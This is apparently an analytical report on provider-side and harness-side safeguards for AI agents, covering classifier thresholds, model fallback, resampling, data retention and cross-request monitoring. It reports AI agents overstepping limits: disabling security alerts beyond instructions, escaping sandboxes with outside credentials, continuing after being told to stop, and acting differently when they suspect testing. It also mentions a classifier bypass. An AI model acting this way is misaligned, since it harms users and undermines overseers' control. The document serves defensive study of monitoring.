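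The 1% figure is hard to reach because the first check has already flagged as suspicious the harmless turns that reach the second. A second classifier that makes the same mistakes as the first would clear few of them. Still, the figure seems achievable. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the first check passed on 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second check flagged fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges it received. This is probably partly because the probe and the separate classifier make less similar mistakes.

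Whether to block without a person's review depends on the costs. With the invented figures used earlier, $50 for a blocked job and $500,000 for a lost directory, blocking saves money once the chance of harm exceeds about 1 in 10,000. When the first check raises an alarm, the chance is already roughly 9 in 10,000. Blocking everything it flags would cost customers about $500,000 a day and prevent $4.5 million in losses. Adding the second check is still worthwhile because it saves about $495,000 in blocked jobs while letting through about $225,000 of those losses.

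This calculation treats a blocked harmless turn as a small, fixed loss. A hospital or a power company whose agent stops during urgent work could lose much more. The calculation also assumes that the provider knows the proportion of harmful turns, which it doesn't. If only one turn in 10 million were harmful, the same classifiers would raise about as many false alarms but catch roughly a tenth as many harmful turns.

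### The safety margin on dual-use work

A classifier produces a score, and the provider decides how high that score must be to trigger a block. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The reason is that much security work is dual-use, which means that attackers and defenders do the same things. In a later post, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

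- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and other destructive malware, offer far more to attackers than to defenders.
- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems.
- Low-risk dual use includes finding software flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and general IT administration.

A penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request. According to Anthropic, they differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The text of the request doesn't show this, so the provider has to refuse both or serve both. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to refuse high-risk dual-use work until it has better ways to restrict access to people it trusts. It also blocks a large share of low-risk requests, because if the classifier's threshold sat exactly at the edge of the dangerous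 requests, small errors would let some of them through.

The margin also limits the damage when someone defeats the classifier. Many methods of defeating it shift its verdict only slightly, so the requests they unblock tend to lie inside the margin. Anthropic places a case from June 2026 in this group. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same ones. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, though that figure covers only one known method and isn't a general detection rate. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

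At first, the safety margin in biology covered even everyday questions. The day after Fable 5 launched, a journalist at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the system switched to a weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but kept refusing dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Some of the earlier caution was evidently avoidable, and the remaining blocks cover requests whose risk depends more on the user's purpose than on the wording.

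The provider can get some of the missing context by checking customers instead of requests. Anthropic lets security teams and life-science organisations apply for fewer restrictions through verification programmes, and it also considers account trust signals. However, verification applies to an account or an organisation, not to whoever is using the API key.

### When a model exceeds its customer's instructions

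Suppose the customer told the agent to leave everything under `/data` alone, and the model proposes `rm -rf /data/builds` anyway. None of the named refusal categories describes this. Anthropic lists general IT administration as a benign use, and deleting old files from one's own server is ordinary administration. A cyber classifier that worked as intended would probably let the command through. The test results for these classifiers are therefore evidence about misuse, and very little evidence of whether the provider would catch an agent that disobeys its customer.

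OpenAI measures the two problems separately. Its *How we measure alignment* describes tests for agents that take destructive actions, exceed their permissions or get around an explicit denial, along with monitoring of agents inside the company. In one internal case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. Changing alert settings is normal work for an administrator. The action was wrong because the user hadn't asked for it, and a filter that sorts requests by dangerous topic doesn't check for that.

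A monitor at the API could compare the instruction with the action, since both are in the transcript. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts unauthorised actions among the things that monitoring should detect in its *Technical primer* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to have a language model review an agent's tool calls, outputs and written reasoning, and to block actions based on its verdict before they cause harm. The provider has all three kinds of evidence. The same researchers found that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

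Such a monitor would probably cost more than a misuse classifier. A first check for biological weapons can rule out most traffic because few conversations come near the subject, whereas almost any tool call could exceed somebody's instructions. The provider could save money by reviewing only calls that delete data, move money or change permissions, but it would then miss harm done through commands that look routine. The reviewing model would also need to follow long conversations, because a later message may have lifted an earlier restriction.

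False alarms may be more common too, because customers seldom define the limits of a job precisely. "Free some disk space" gives the agent permission to delete something. If the customer also wrote "leave `/data` alone", the monitor can apply that rule and stop a command that would delete `/data` before the harness receives it. But the customer may have simply assumed that no competent person would delete the only copy of the company's software. In that case the command violates nothing in the transcript, and someone would have to look inside the directory to find out what it contained.

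## Handing a request to another model, or sampling again

A provider that withholds an output must still send the harness a reply. A refusal is simplest, but it can end an agent's job after hours of useful work. The provider can instead keep the job going by passing the request to a different model (the commercial form of deferral) or by drawing another output from the same model (resampling). How much either method improves safety depends on why the first output was bad.

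### How server-side fallback works

Suppose an agent running on Claude Fable 5 is clearing disk space and opens a log full of malware names. The harness returns the log as a tool result, and Anthropic's cyber classifier declines the request. If the customer has set the request's `fallbacks` field to `"default"`, the API then runs the same request on the model Anthropic recommends for that policy category, probably Claude Opus 4.8 here, and the harness receives a single response.

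According to Anthropic, the response's `model` field names the model that answered. A `fallback` block marks where one model's output ends and the other's begins, and the usage record lists every attempt. Some refusals stand even with fallback on. For example, requests for the model's hidden reasoning have no recommended fallback. If the second model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal and the name of a model to try directly.

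The log stays in the conversation, so Fable 5 would probably decline the next request too. For about an hour, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model, as long as they also set `fallbacks`. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. For this, the API stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the conversation and the name of the model that answered, but not the messages. The routing is best-effort, so Fable 5 may run again at any time.

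One suspicious log can move the next hour of a job to a weaker model, even if the remaining steps have nothing to do with security. The harness may not detect the switch, because a response routed this way has no `fallback` block. If the job uses several agents at once, only the agent that received the refusal moves to the weaker model (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*).

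### A switch partway through an answer

With streaming, a classifier may decline after the harness has received part of the answer. The API then closes the unfinished block, inserts the `fallback` block, and has the second model continue from where the text stopped. The second model receives only the text of the first model's response, not its reasoning or tool calls. Without streaming, the API leaves out the partial answer and the second model starts from the original request.

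On the next turn, the harness has to keep the first model's text but drop its reasoning and its calls to the customer's own tools. Bricken and colleagues give a practical reason for dropping the calls: their arguments are in JSON, a structured format that software can't parse if a call is cut off midway. The harness also has to drop such calls if they were complete before the switch, because the second model never received them and a history containing them would misrepresent what it was working from. Calls to tools that Anthropic hosts can stay if they have a matching result.

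If the harness has already run `rm -rf /data/builds` and then drops the call as instructed, the conversation contains no record of the deletion. The second model may then plan around files that no longer exist. A safer harness would run nothing until the response ends, or would tell the second model which commands it had already run.

The second model usually also loses the reasoning from earlier turns. Only Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can read Fable 5.1's reasoning blocks, for example, so the API drops them when any other model takes over. If Opus 4.8 took over, it would receive the earlier commands and results but not the reasons for them.

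### Who decides what

| Decision | Provider's part | Customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the first model may answer | Runs the classifier | None for a single request; verified organisations can get looser limits |
| Whether a second model tries | Offers this on some models and platforms | Opts in on each API request |
| Which model tries | Publishes the permitted models and sets a default for each category | Accepts the default or names up to three permitted models |
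| Whether later turns stay with it | Remembers the switch for about an hour | Can keep using that model for longer |
| What happens after a final refusal | Can decline again | Can change the request, retry by hand or use another company's model |

Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off. On the API, switching is off by default, which seems sensible because a bank that has tested its agent on one model may not want an untested one to take over. But there is no account-wide setting, and a customer can easily forget to opt in on a less visible path, such as the code behind a retry button.

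Server-side fallback is in beta on Anthropic's API and on the version of Claude that Anthropic manages on Google Cloud. Elsewhere, customers can use client-side fallback, in which Anthropic's software library detects the refusal and sends the request to the next model on the customer's list. Customers can also write the retry themselves. These rules are specific to Anthropic. If a harness also uses OpenAI's or Google's models, their APIs may treat a declined request differently.

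The provider can enforce the refusal, but it can't make the customer accept a substitute. This limit reduces safety only slightly, because a customer who doesn't opt in still gets the refusal.

### How often requests fall back

Anthropic reported at launch that fallback occurred in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, recorded fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The two figures are compatible because benchmark tasks and ordinary sessions are different units and cover a different mix of subjects.

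Anthropic has since recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. These are relative falls, so we can't tell from them what share of sessions now falls back. They also come from Anthropic's own products (claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork), so customers with their own harnesses may have quite different rates. A security company will presumably see far more fallbacks than a law firm.

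### Is a fallback model a trusted model?

Deferral in AI control depends on trust in the second model, but Anthropic picks fallback models for a different reason. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Opus 5 takes over flagged biology requests because it has less biological capability and so can't help a malicious user as much. Trusted monitoring and deferral also address the risk that a model acts against its user.

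Lower capability can also be a reason for trust in that second sense, because a model too weak to plan and hide sabotage may be safe to rely on even if its training failed. But Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are strong general models, and deleting `/data/builds` takes no special skill.

The test results suggest that a switch would help only slightly in such a case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, rates the model underlying both as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 on alignment. That model did slightly worse on reckless tool use, meaning consequential actions that go beyond the user's request and may be hard to reverse. Opus 4.8 may therefore be a little less likely to delete the wrong directory.

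A less capable model is not always better behaved. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, while Sonnet 5.5, from a less capable line, did so in 5.1% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than earlier models that it was being tested, so its low figure may overstate how well it behaves in real use.

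There is better evidence that fallback helps against misuse. In about 440 investigations, Anthropic had a model try to get harmful help from Fable 5 with its classifiers and fallback in place. Requests fell back to Opus in over half of the conversation transcripts, and Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse overall than Opus 4.8 with its own classifiers.

The difference between these two kinds of trust affects how readily a provider should switch. With the invented figures used earlier, $50 for a blocked job and $500,000 for a lost directory, blocking was worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeded about 1 in 10,000. Suppose that handing over a harmless job costs only C = $5, because the weaker model usually finishes it. Let H be the $500,000 loss and r the chance that the second model does the same damage the first would have done. Switching is then better than letting the first model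 continue when the chance of harm, p, satisfies

p > C / (C + (1 − r)H).

If the second model never does the damage (r = 0), the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000, and the provider can hand the request over on much weaker suspicion. But both models work from the same transcript. If neither can detect that the directory holds the only copy, r might be 0.9, which would raise the threshold back to 1 in 10,000.

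A provider could use the same mechanism to build something closer to deferral in the original sense. It would need to add a monitor that compares actions with the customer's instructions, and a second model chosen for its record on destructive actions. Anthropic's documented system switches models only when a safety classifier declines a request, so an agent that disobeyed its customer without triggering the classifier would probably continue.

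### The dispute over invisible safeguards

Fable 5 launched with the hidden safeguard mentioned earlier, which weakened its answers to requests about developing frontier language models. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* lists the methods Anthropic named for doing this: changing the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's activations), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (retraining a small set of weights).

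According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Many researchers objected anyway. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access appalling. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, arguing that Anthropic would keep its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's.

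Anthropic apologised the day after launch and said it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. The company said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. This explanation has some merit, and Anthropic did warn that users might see more false positives as it refined the visible version. But secrecy also affects the other 99.97% of traffic, because no customer can show that its own requests weren't among those altered.

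Forethought concludes that providers should take guarantees about what runs when a request is answered as seriously as their published rules for model behaviour. The customer can't verify what produced a tool call, and has only the provider's word for the `model` field. The provider likewise can't verify what the harness does with the call.

### Drawing again from the same model

A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same request can produce a destructive command in one sample and a harmless one in the next. If a provider's monitor flags an output before delivery, the provider can sample again without involving the harness.

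Anthropic's guide to refusals describes switching to another model, but it doesn't describe the provider sampling again when an output fails a check. It warns that resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal. The lack of documentation is weak evidence that a provider doesn't resample, because the customer would receive only the output that passed.

Sampling again can't help when something in the input, such as a malware log, caused the alarm, because it is still there on the second attempt. It can help when the model happened to write something bad. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad, and the monitor catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. In 100,000 turns, it flags 800 of the 1,000 bad outputs, along with 990 good ones. If the provider blocks everything flagged, it refuses 1,790 turns and delivers 200 bad outputs.

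Suppose the provider samples once more for each of those 1,790 turns and refuses only if the monitor flags the second output too. If the samples are independent, about 18 of the new outputs are bad, and the monitor misses about four of them. The provider then delivers 204 bad outputs in total and refuses only 32 turns.

The result changes if the bad outputs come from the context, for example because the customer is asking for something harmful or the model is pursuing a goal of its own. In the worst case, every draw in those contexts is bad, so all 800 redraws that follow a correct alarm are bad too, and the monitor misses 160 of them.

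| Policy | Bad outputs delivered | Turns refused |
|---|---|---|
| Block every flagged output | 0.20% | 1.79% |
| Redraw once, independent draws | 0.204% | 0.03% |
| Redraw once, every draw bad in bad contexts | 0.36% | 0.65% |

When the draws are independent, almost all of the benefit of resampling is in usefulness. An agent that takes 100 turns would be refused at least once about 84% of the time with blocking, but about 3% of the time with a redraw. Resampling doesn't make the agent safer, because the 200 bad outputs that the monitor missed the first time are still sent unchanged.

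The provider can, however, give up some of that usefulness for safety by making the monitor stricter. Suppose a stricter setting catches 95% of bad outputs but wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If the provider simply blocked every flagged output, it would refuse nearly 11% of turns, which few customers would accept. If it instead redraws each flagged output once, independently, it refuses about 1.2% of turns and delivers bad outputs on 0.055%. Both rates are lower than with blocking at the original setting.

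If the context makes every draw bad, each redraw is another chance for a bad output to get past the monitor. At the original setting, one redraw raises the share delivered from 0.20% to 0.36%, and five would raise it to 0.74%. These figures assume the monitor's misses are independent between draws. If the second output closely resembles the first, the monitor will probably catch it again, and the true figure will be nearer 0.20%. Real traffic is presumably a mixture, and if half of the bad outputs came from contexts like this, one redraw would raise the share delivered to about 0.28%.

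A provider should therefore limit redraws and treat a second alarm as strong evidence that the turn is bad. In the worst case, about 45% of first alarms are correct, but more than 98% of the turns flagged twice are bad. Handing the request to a different model may also help, because that model won't necessarily fail in the same contexts. If it gave a bad output on only a tenth of the 800 correctly flagged turns, and its answers were also checked, about 16 more bad outputs would be delivered, compared with 160 from redrawing. If both models were willing to fulfil a bad request, switching models would do no better than a redraw.

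### Cost, streaming and the harness's own retries

Sampling 1.79% of turns again adds less than 2% to the cost of generating output, if the second samples are about as long as the first. Switching models costs more each time, because the new model has to process the whole conversation from the beginning. Bricken and colleagues say this normally costs 1.25 to 2 times the base input price. Anthropic gives customers a credit so that they pay only the rate for cached text, which is 10% of the base price.

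The delay is also modest. In the earlier example, the model took 50 seconds to write a long tool call. If every turn took that long, a 200-turn job would take nearly three hours, and redrawing 1.79% of turns would add about three minutes.

Streaming is a bigger obstacle, since the provider can't take back text the harness has already received. If it samples again from the point where the monitor intervened, the new sample starts from the same suspicious text and so isn't independent of the first. The provider can avoid this by holding back the whole output. It could also stream the text but hold back the tool calls, and resample only those. That would suit agents fairly well, although a person reading along might see an explanation that doesn't match the final tool call.

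The customer's harness can also retry, and many harnesses do so automatically after a network error. If the harness retries refusals too, it adds samples that the provider didn't plan for, and in bad contexts these have the same effect as the provider's own resampling. The provider can counter this by looking for repeated requests, and Anthropic counts refused requests against the customer's rate limits. For well-meaning customers, Anthropic recommends retrying on a different model and limiting retries for each request, since one turn can involve several agents and therefore several refusals.

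A harness can also have a good reason to ask the same model again. It might look inside `/data/builds`, find no backup, discard the deletion command before running it, and ask for another. The provider then receives the same request twice, as it would from someone repeatedly trying to get a dangerous answer past the monitor.

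## Monitoring across requests when customers want no data kept

A provider can recognise a repeated request, or harm that someone spreads over several conversations, only if it has kept some record of earlier requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of a person who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Someone in the company's own IT department might ask either question, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in. A provider that deletes each conversation straight away, as many banks and law firms want, can't connect the two.

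### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose attackers control 1 in 100,000 accounts. Suppose also that 3% of an attacker's requests are of some mildly suspicious kind, compared with 1% of an ordinary customer's. Each such request is then three times likelier under misuse. Bayes' rule combines the evidence from n independent requests:

posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ.

Here L₁ is how many times more likely the first request is under misuse than under ordinary use, and so on. One suspicious request raises the chance of misuse from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100,000, which is far too low to act on. Ten of them multiply the odds by 3¹⁰ = 59,049, to about 0.59 to 1, which is about a 37% chance of misuse. A classifier that scores each request separately can't detect this pattern, because none of the ten is suspicious enough by itself.

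If requests really were independent, the provider wouldn't need to keep any text. It could store one number per account and update it after every request, including the ordinary ones. (The ordinary ones count too: ten suspicious requests out of ten are strong evidence of misuse, but ten out of 1,000 are what an ordinary account would send.)

But real requests are related to each other, which can ruin the calculation. Suppose 1 in 1,000 accounts belongs to a security team that asks these questions as often as an attacker does. A single suspicious request is still about three times more likely under misuse, but ten in a row raise the chance of misuse to only about 1%, because security teams outnumber attackers a hundred to one and both are equally likely to send those ten requests. Similarly, if a network fault makes a harness send the same request ten times, that is one piece of evidence,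 and the chance of misuse should stay near 3 in 100,000. Correcting for either problem requires examining what the requests were about, which is a good reason to keep the text.

The provider also has to link the requests. If the ten requests come from five accounts that it can't connect, two from each, the chance of misuse for each account reaches only 9 in 100,000. But linking requests from different people is also a mistake. When a company sends one `user_id` for all its employees, ten people who each ask one innocent question can look like one suspicious person.

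### Default logs and zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if needed to comply with the law or prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier scores. Customers with OpenAI's approval can choose zero data retention (ZDR), which excludes their content from these logs. Under ZDR, OpenAI's safety classifiers still check each request as it arrives, and the only content OpenAI keeps for manual review is images that a scan flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

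Anthropic's zero data retention (ZDR) agreement prohibits storing the content of prompts and outputs. If the customer turns on prompt caching, Anthropic temporarily stores limited metadata and hashes of prompts so it can tell whether the customer has sent the same text before.

ZDR also affects who runs the agent. OpenAI doesn't offer ZDR on the API endpoints that store conversations or agents, so a ZDR customer generally has to keep an agent's history in its own harness. The provider therefore often can't observe the harnesses of the customers it keeps the least data about.

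### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) as a standard option on its strongest models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. *Covered Models* lists every Fable and Mythos release from version 5 to version 5.2.

Anthropic retains the conversations because espionage, data extortion and repeated probing of its safeguards may become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

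In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that its 30-day retention policy would be unpopular and would pose real risks to its commercial success, especially if competitors didn't follow. That makes it more believable that the company considers retention necessary, but it doesn't show that 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argues only for storage over "a meaningful period of time".

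### How the rule reached customers of cloud resellers

A bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock has its contract and its settings with Amazon Web Services (AWS), so AWS had to put Anthropic's rule into effect. AWS's *Data retention*, as it stood in June, describes a setting that the customer can apply to a whole account or to one project:

| Setting | Who may keep prompts and responses | Claude Fable 5 |
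|---|---|---|
| `none` | Nobody | Unavailable |
| `default` | AWS, if the model's policy calls for it | Unavailable |
| `provider_data_share` | AWS, and the model's developer if the model requires it | Available |

A customer who chose `none` and then called Fable 5 got an error. The customer had to select `provider_data_share` to use the model, and AWS then shared the prompts and outputs with Anthropic for up to 30 days. Selecting that setting didn't expose the customer's use of other models. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, accepts the same setting but doesn't require sharing, so its traffic stays with AWS.

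A gap appears when a classifier declines a request to Fable 5 and the customer retries it on Opus 4.8. AWS applies Opus 4.8's rules to the retry and doesn't share the answer with Anthropic, so Anthropic's record of the conversation can end at the request the classifier declined. The gap is probably tolerable because Opus 4.8 is weaker and can help an attacker less, but any later review of the whole conversation will be missing evidence.

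The arrangement seems to have changed since June. According to Anthropic's current help page, which covers models released at the end of August, retained Bedrock data stays in AWS and data from Google's platform stays in Google Cloud. If so, Anthropic can't directly compare a Bedrock customer's traffic with traffic on its own API, and the cloud company has to do more of the detection.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

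OpenAI proposed a different compromise in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read the requests.

Suppose a bank with ZDR runs an agent on OpenAI's API. OpenAI's existing classifiers still check each request separately. The prompts and responses go into storage that the bank controls, and OpenAI's automated systems analyse related interactions together. If they find a risk, the bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The bank investigates using its own records and can choose to send some of them to OpenAI, for example to appeal against a decision.

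In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys, so they can't read the content. But the automated systems have to process readable text, so the customer still has to trust OpenAI's software.

OpenAI's current documentation describes a related option called Private Retention, which OpenAI may require of a ZDR customer for particular models after giving written notice. The content is then stored in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure, and no person reviews it unless the law requires it. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests. Sampling protects privacy but leaves less evidence to combine across requests. If none of the ten suspicious requests were flagged and only two were sampled, the estimated chance of misuse would be 0.009% instead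 of 37%.

OpenAI began the rollout in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. The documentation now refers customers to a setup guide and to a technical white paper, which OpenAI had promised for the same month. A companion product, Private Inference, is in alpha testing. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes isolated hardware that hides prompts and responses from OpenAI even while the model processes them. Any safety classifier that needs the text would presumably have to run inside the same isolated environment.

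### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic presented a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. EFS keeps the 30-day record but lets the customer hold it. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on its Fable models for their internal business applications. EFS opened in public beta on 23 November.

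EFS stores prompts and responses in the customer's own Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage account, and Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copies. The customer controls the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, performs "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. The software looks for patterns such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials.

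If the software finds something, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that it includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. The case contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic's announcement mentioned flags going only to the customer. Metz reports that Anthropic also gets an alert, though it can't open the related data. This is probably the design's most important detail for dealing with misuse by customers.

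Cloud resellers play a larger role here than under the June rule. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches have moved closer together. In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. By November, Anthropic was offering its enterprise customers much the same arrangement.

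Separate storage makes it harder to find an attack that involves several customers. The software can easily compare accounts within one company because their records are stored together. It can compare two banks only if something derived from each bank's records leaves that bank's storage. This could be an alert, and a provider might notice that five customers had the same kind of alert in one week. But if an attack consists of ten suspicious requests spread evenly across five customers, each customer has only two, which are unlikely to trigger an alert.

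### The case for privacy

Customers had practical objections to the June rule. A regulated company may have to notify its own customers and change their contracts when another firm starts holding its data. Other rules restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. The company already has staff with the training and clearance to read this material, while a reviewer at Anthropic usually has neither. A provider holding a month of prompts from every large bank would also be an attractive target for thieves.

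Privacy can also help safety, because a bank that refuses to share its data may otherwise move its agents to a provider that monitors them less and doesn't compare its requests over time. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving safety systems, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and verifiable hardware can support strong safeguards without routine access by people. Tetali also lists problems these systems raise, including appeals, incidents and software updates. After each update, a customer who had checked the monitoring software has to check the new version or trust it.

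Under EFS, the provider's own staff can no longer read flagged conversations. Anthropic agrees that human review helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. The reviewer now works for the customer, who also has to pay for the work. Careful banks will presumably review their alerts well, but a small company that turns on EFS because its contract requires it may leave its alerts unread.

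### If the customer is the problem

When a thief uses a stolen API key, it makes sense to alert the customer, who is a victim. The customer can see which machine normally uses the key and can replace the key within minutes. Anthropic reports having seen such thefts. The thief's requests can look ordinary when viewed one at a time. Alerting the customer also makes sense when the culprit is a dishonest employee, as long as someone else reads the alerts.

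If the company itself is misusing the model, the alert goes to the people responsible for the misuse. But OpenAI still has the category and severity, Anthropic has an alert and some metadata, and either can suspend an account without reading any prompts.

It is much harder to tell whether a suspension would be justified. If an alert meant a 37% chance of misuse, a provider that suspended every flagged account would be wrong about six times in ten. If security teams caused most of the alerts, it would be wrong about 99 times in 100. Vetting customers in advance would reduce the number of attackers, but a larger share of the alerts would be false. If vetting cut the share of attackers from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the same ten requests would indicate only about a 6% chance of misuse.

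The provider can ask the customer to share the flagged transcripts, and a refusal is some evidence of misuse. As an invented example, suppose 70% of misusing customers would refuse, compared with 10% of honest ones. A refusal would raise the chance of misuse from 37% to about 80%. But many honest customers chose these schemes because they aren't free to share their records. If half of honest customers would refuse, the chance rises only to about 45%. Refusals are therefore least informative among regulated companies, the customers the two systems were designed for.

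OpenAI has documented a further step, which it calls Safety Retention. It can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that classifiers flag. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, so a dishonest customer knows to be careful, and OpenAI probably still can't read the earlier conversations. Even so, it can get evidence without the customer's cooperation.

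Anthropic reserves a similar right to withdraw the temporary ZDR it offered before EFS in response to misuse. Its usage policy and real-time classifiers apply to those customers regardless. It would be sensible for Anthropic to keep the same right under EFS, but OpenAI's published terms are currently more explicit about how staff could come to read a suspect customer's content.

Both providers, then, learn enough to restrict a customer but often too little to be confident that they should. When the evidence is this weak, a milder response would be better than suspension, such as limiting the account to less capable models until the customer explains the alert. This would keep an attacker from using the strongest model, though it would also delay an honest security team somewhat.

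### When the agent is the problem

Both companies also want to catch agents that exceed their authority. OpenAI's example is an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Anthropic lists "autonomous misbehavior" as a concern, and Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database without permission. Customers want to know about such cases, so a system that sends them the details suits these cases well.

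A provider can sometimes tell from a single request whether an agent kept working after being told to stop. The harness normally resends the whole conversation, so the latest request may contain both the order to stop and everything the agent did afterwards. A record of several requests helps when the harness has shortened the history, or when a user stops one agent and another continues the job in a separate session.

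A scan of stored transcripts comes too late to prevent the deletion of `/data/builds`, but the customer might still stop the agent before it deletes a second directory.

Like the live traffic, the stored transcripts don't reliably show what the harness did with a command. The customer's security team can compare the flagged transcript with the server's logs to find out whether the command ran, and on which machine, but neither scheme gives the provider those logs.

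## Monitoring inside the customer's harness

The customer's harness receives `rm -rf /data/builds` before the command runs, and the harness is usually on or near the machine that holds the directory. It can therefore look up what the provider has to guess, such as whether the machine is a disposable container or the production server. Whether it does depends on how the customer set it up.

### The path of one command

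In Claude Code, the first check can be a hook. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example similar to the disk-space job, in which the model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`. The harness passes the command to the hook, a short script that finds `rm -rf` and returns a denial with a reason. Claude Code then blocks the call and gives the model the reason. If the script returns nothing, the call still goes through the remaining checks.

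That script uses only information the provider already has, and it would also block the harmless deletion in the container. A better hook would read the machine's name, check whether the latest backup of `/data/builds` finished, and deny the command only on a production server without a finished backup. This might take twenty lines of code, and a classifier at the API boundary couldn't match it because it can't run those checks.

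Claude Code checks fixed "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, and a deny rule applies even if a hook approved the call. The rules match the text of a command, and Anthropic warns that rules about a command's arguments are fragile because there are many ways to write the same operation. Fixed rules also can't account for what the user wanted. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* would always forbid `rm -rf /`, but would allow an agent to delete database records if the user had asked it to "clean up my test data".

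A reviewing model can make that comparison. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews shell commands and other actions that could do real damage. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from arguing for its own action, and leaving out the results keeps hostile text in files and web pages away from the classifier. The classifier therefore works from less of the transcript than the provider has. Anthropic has since given it some local facts, such as whether a repository has uncommitted work that a command would discard.

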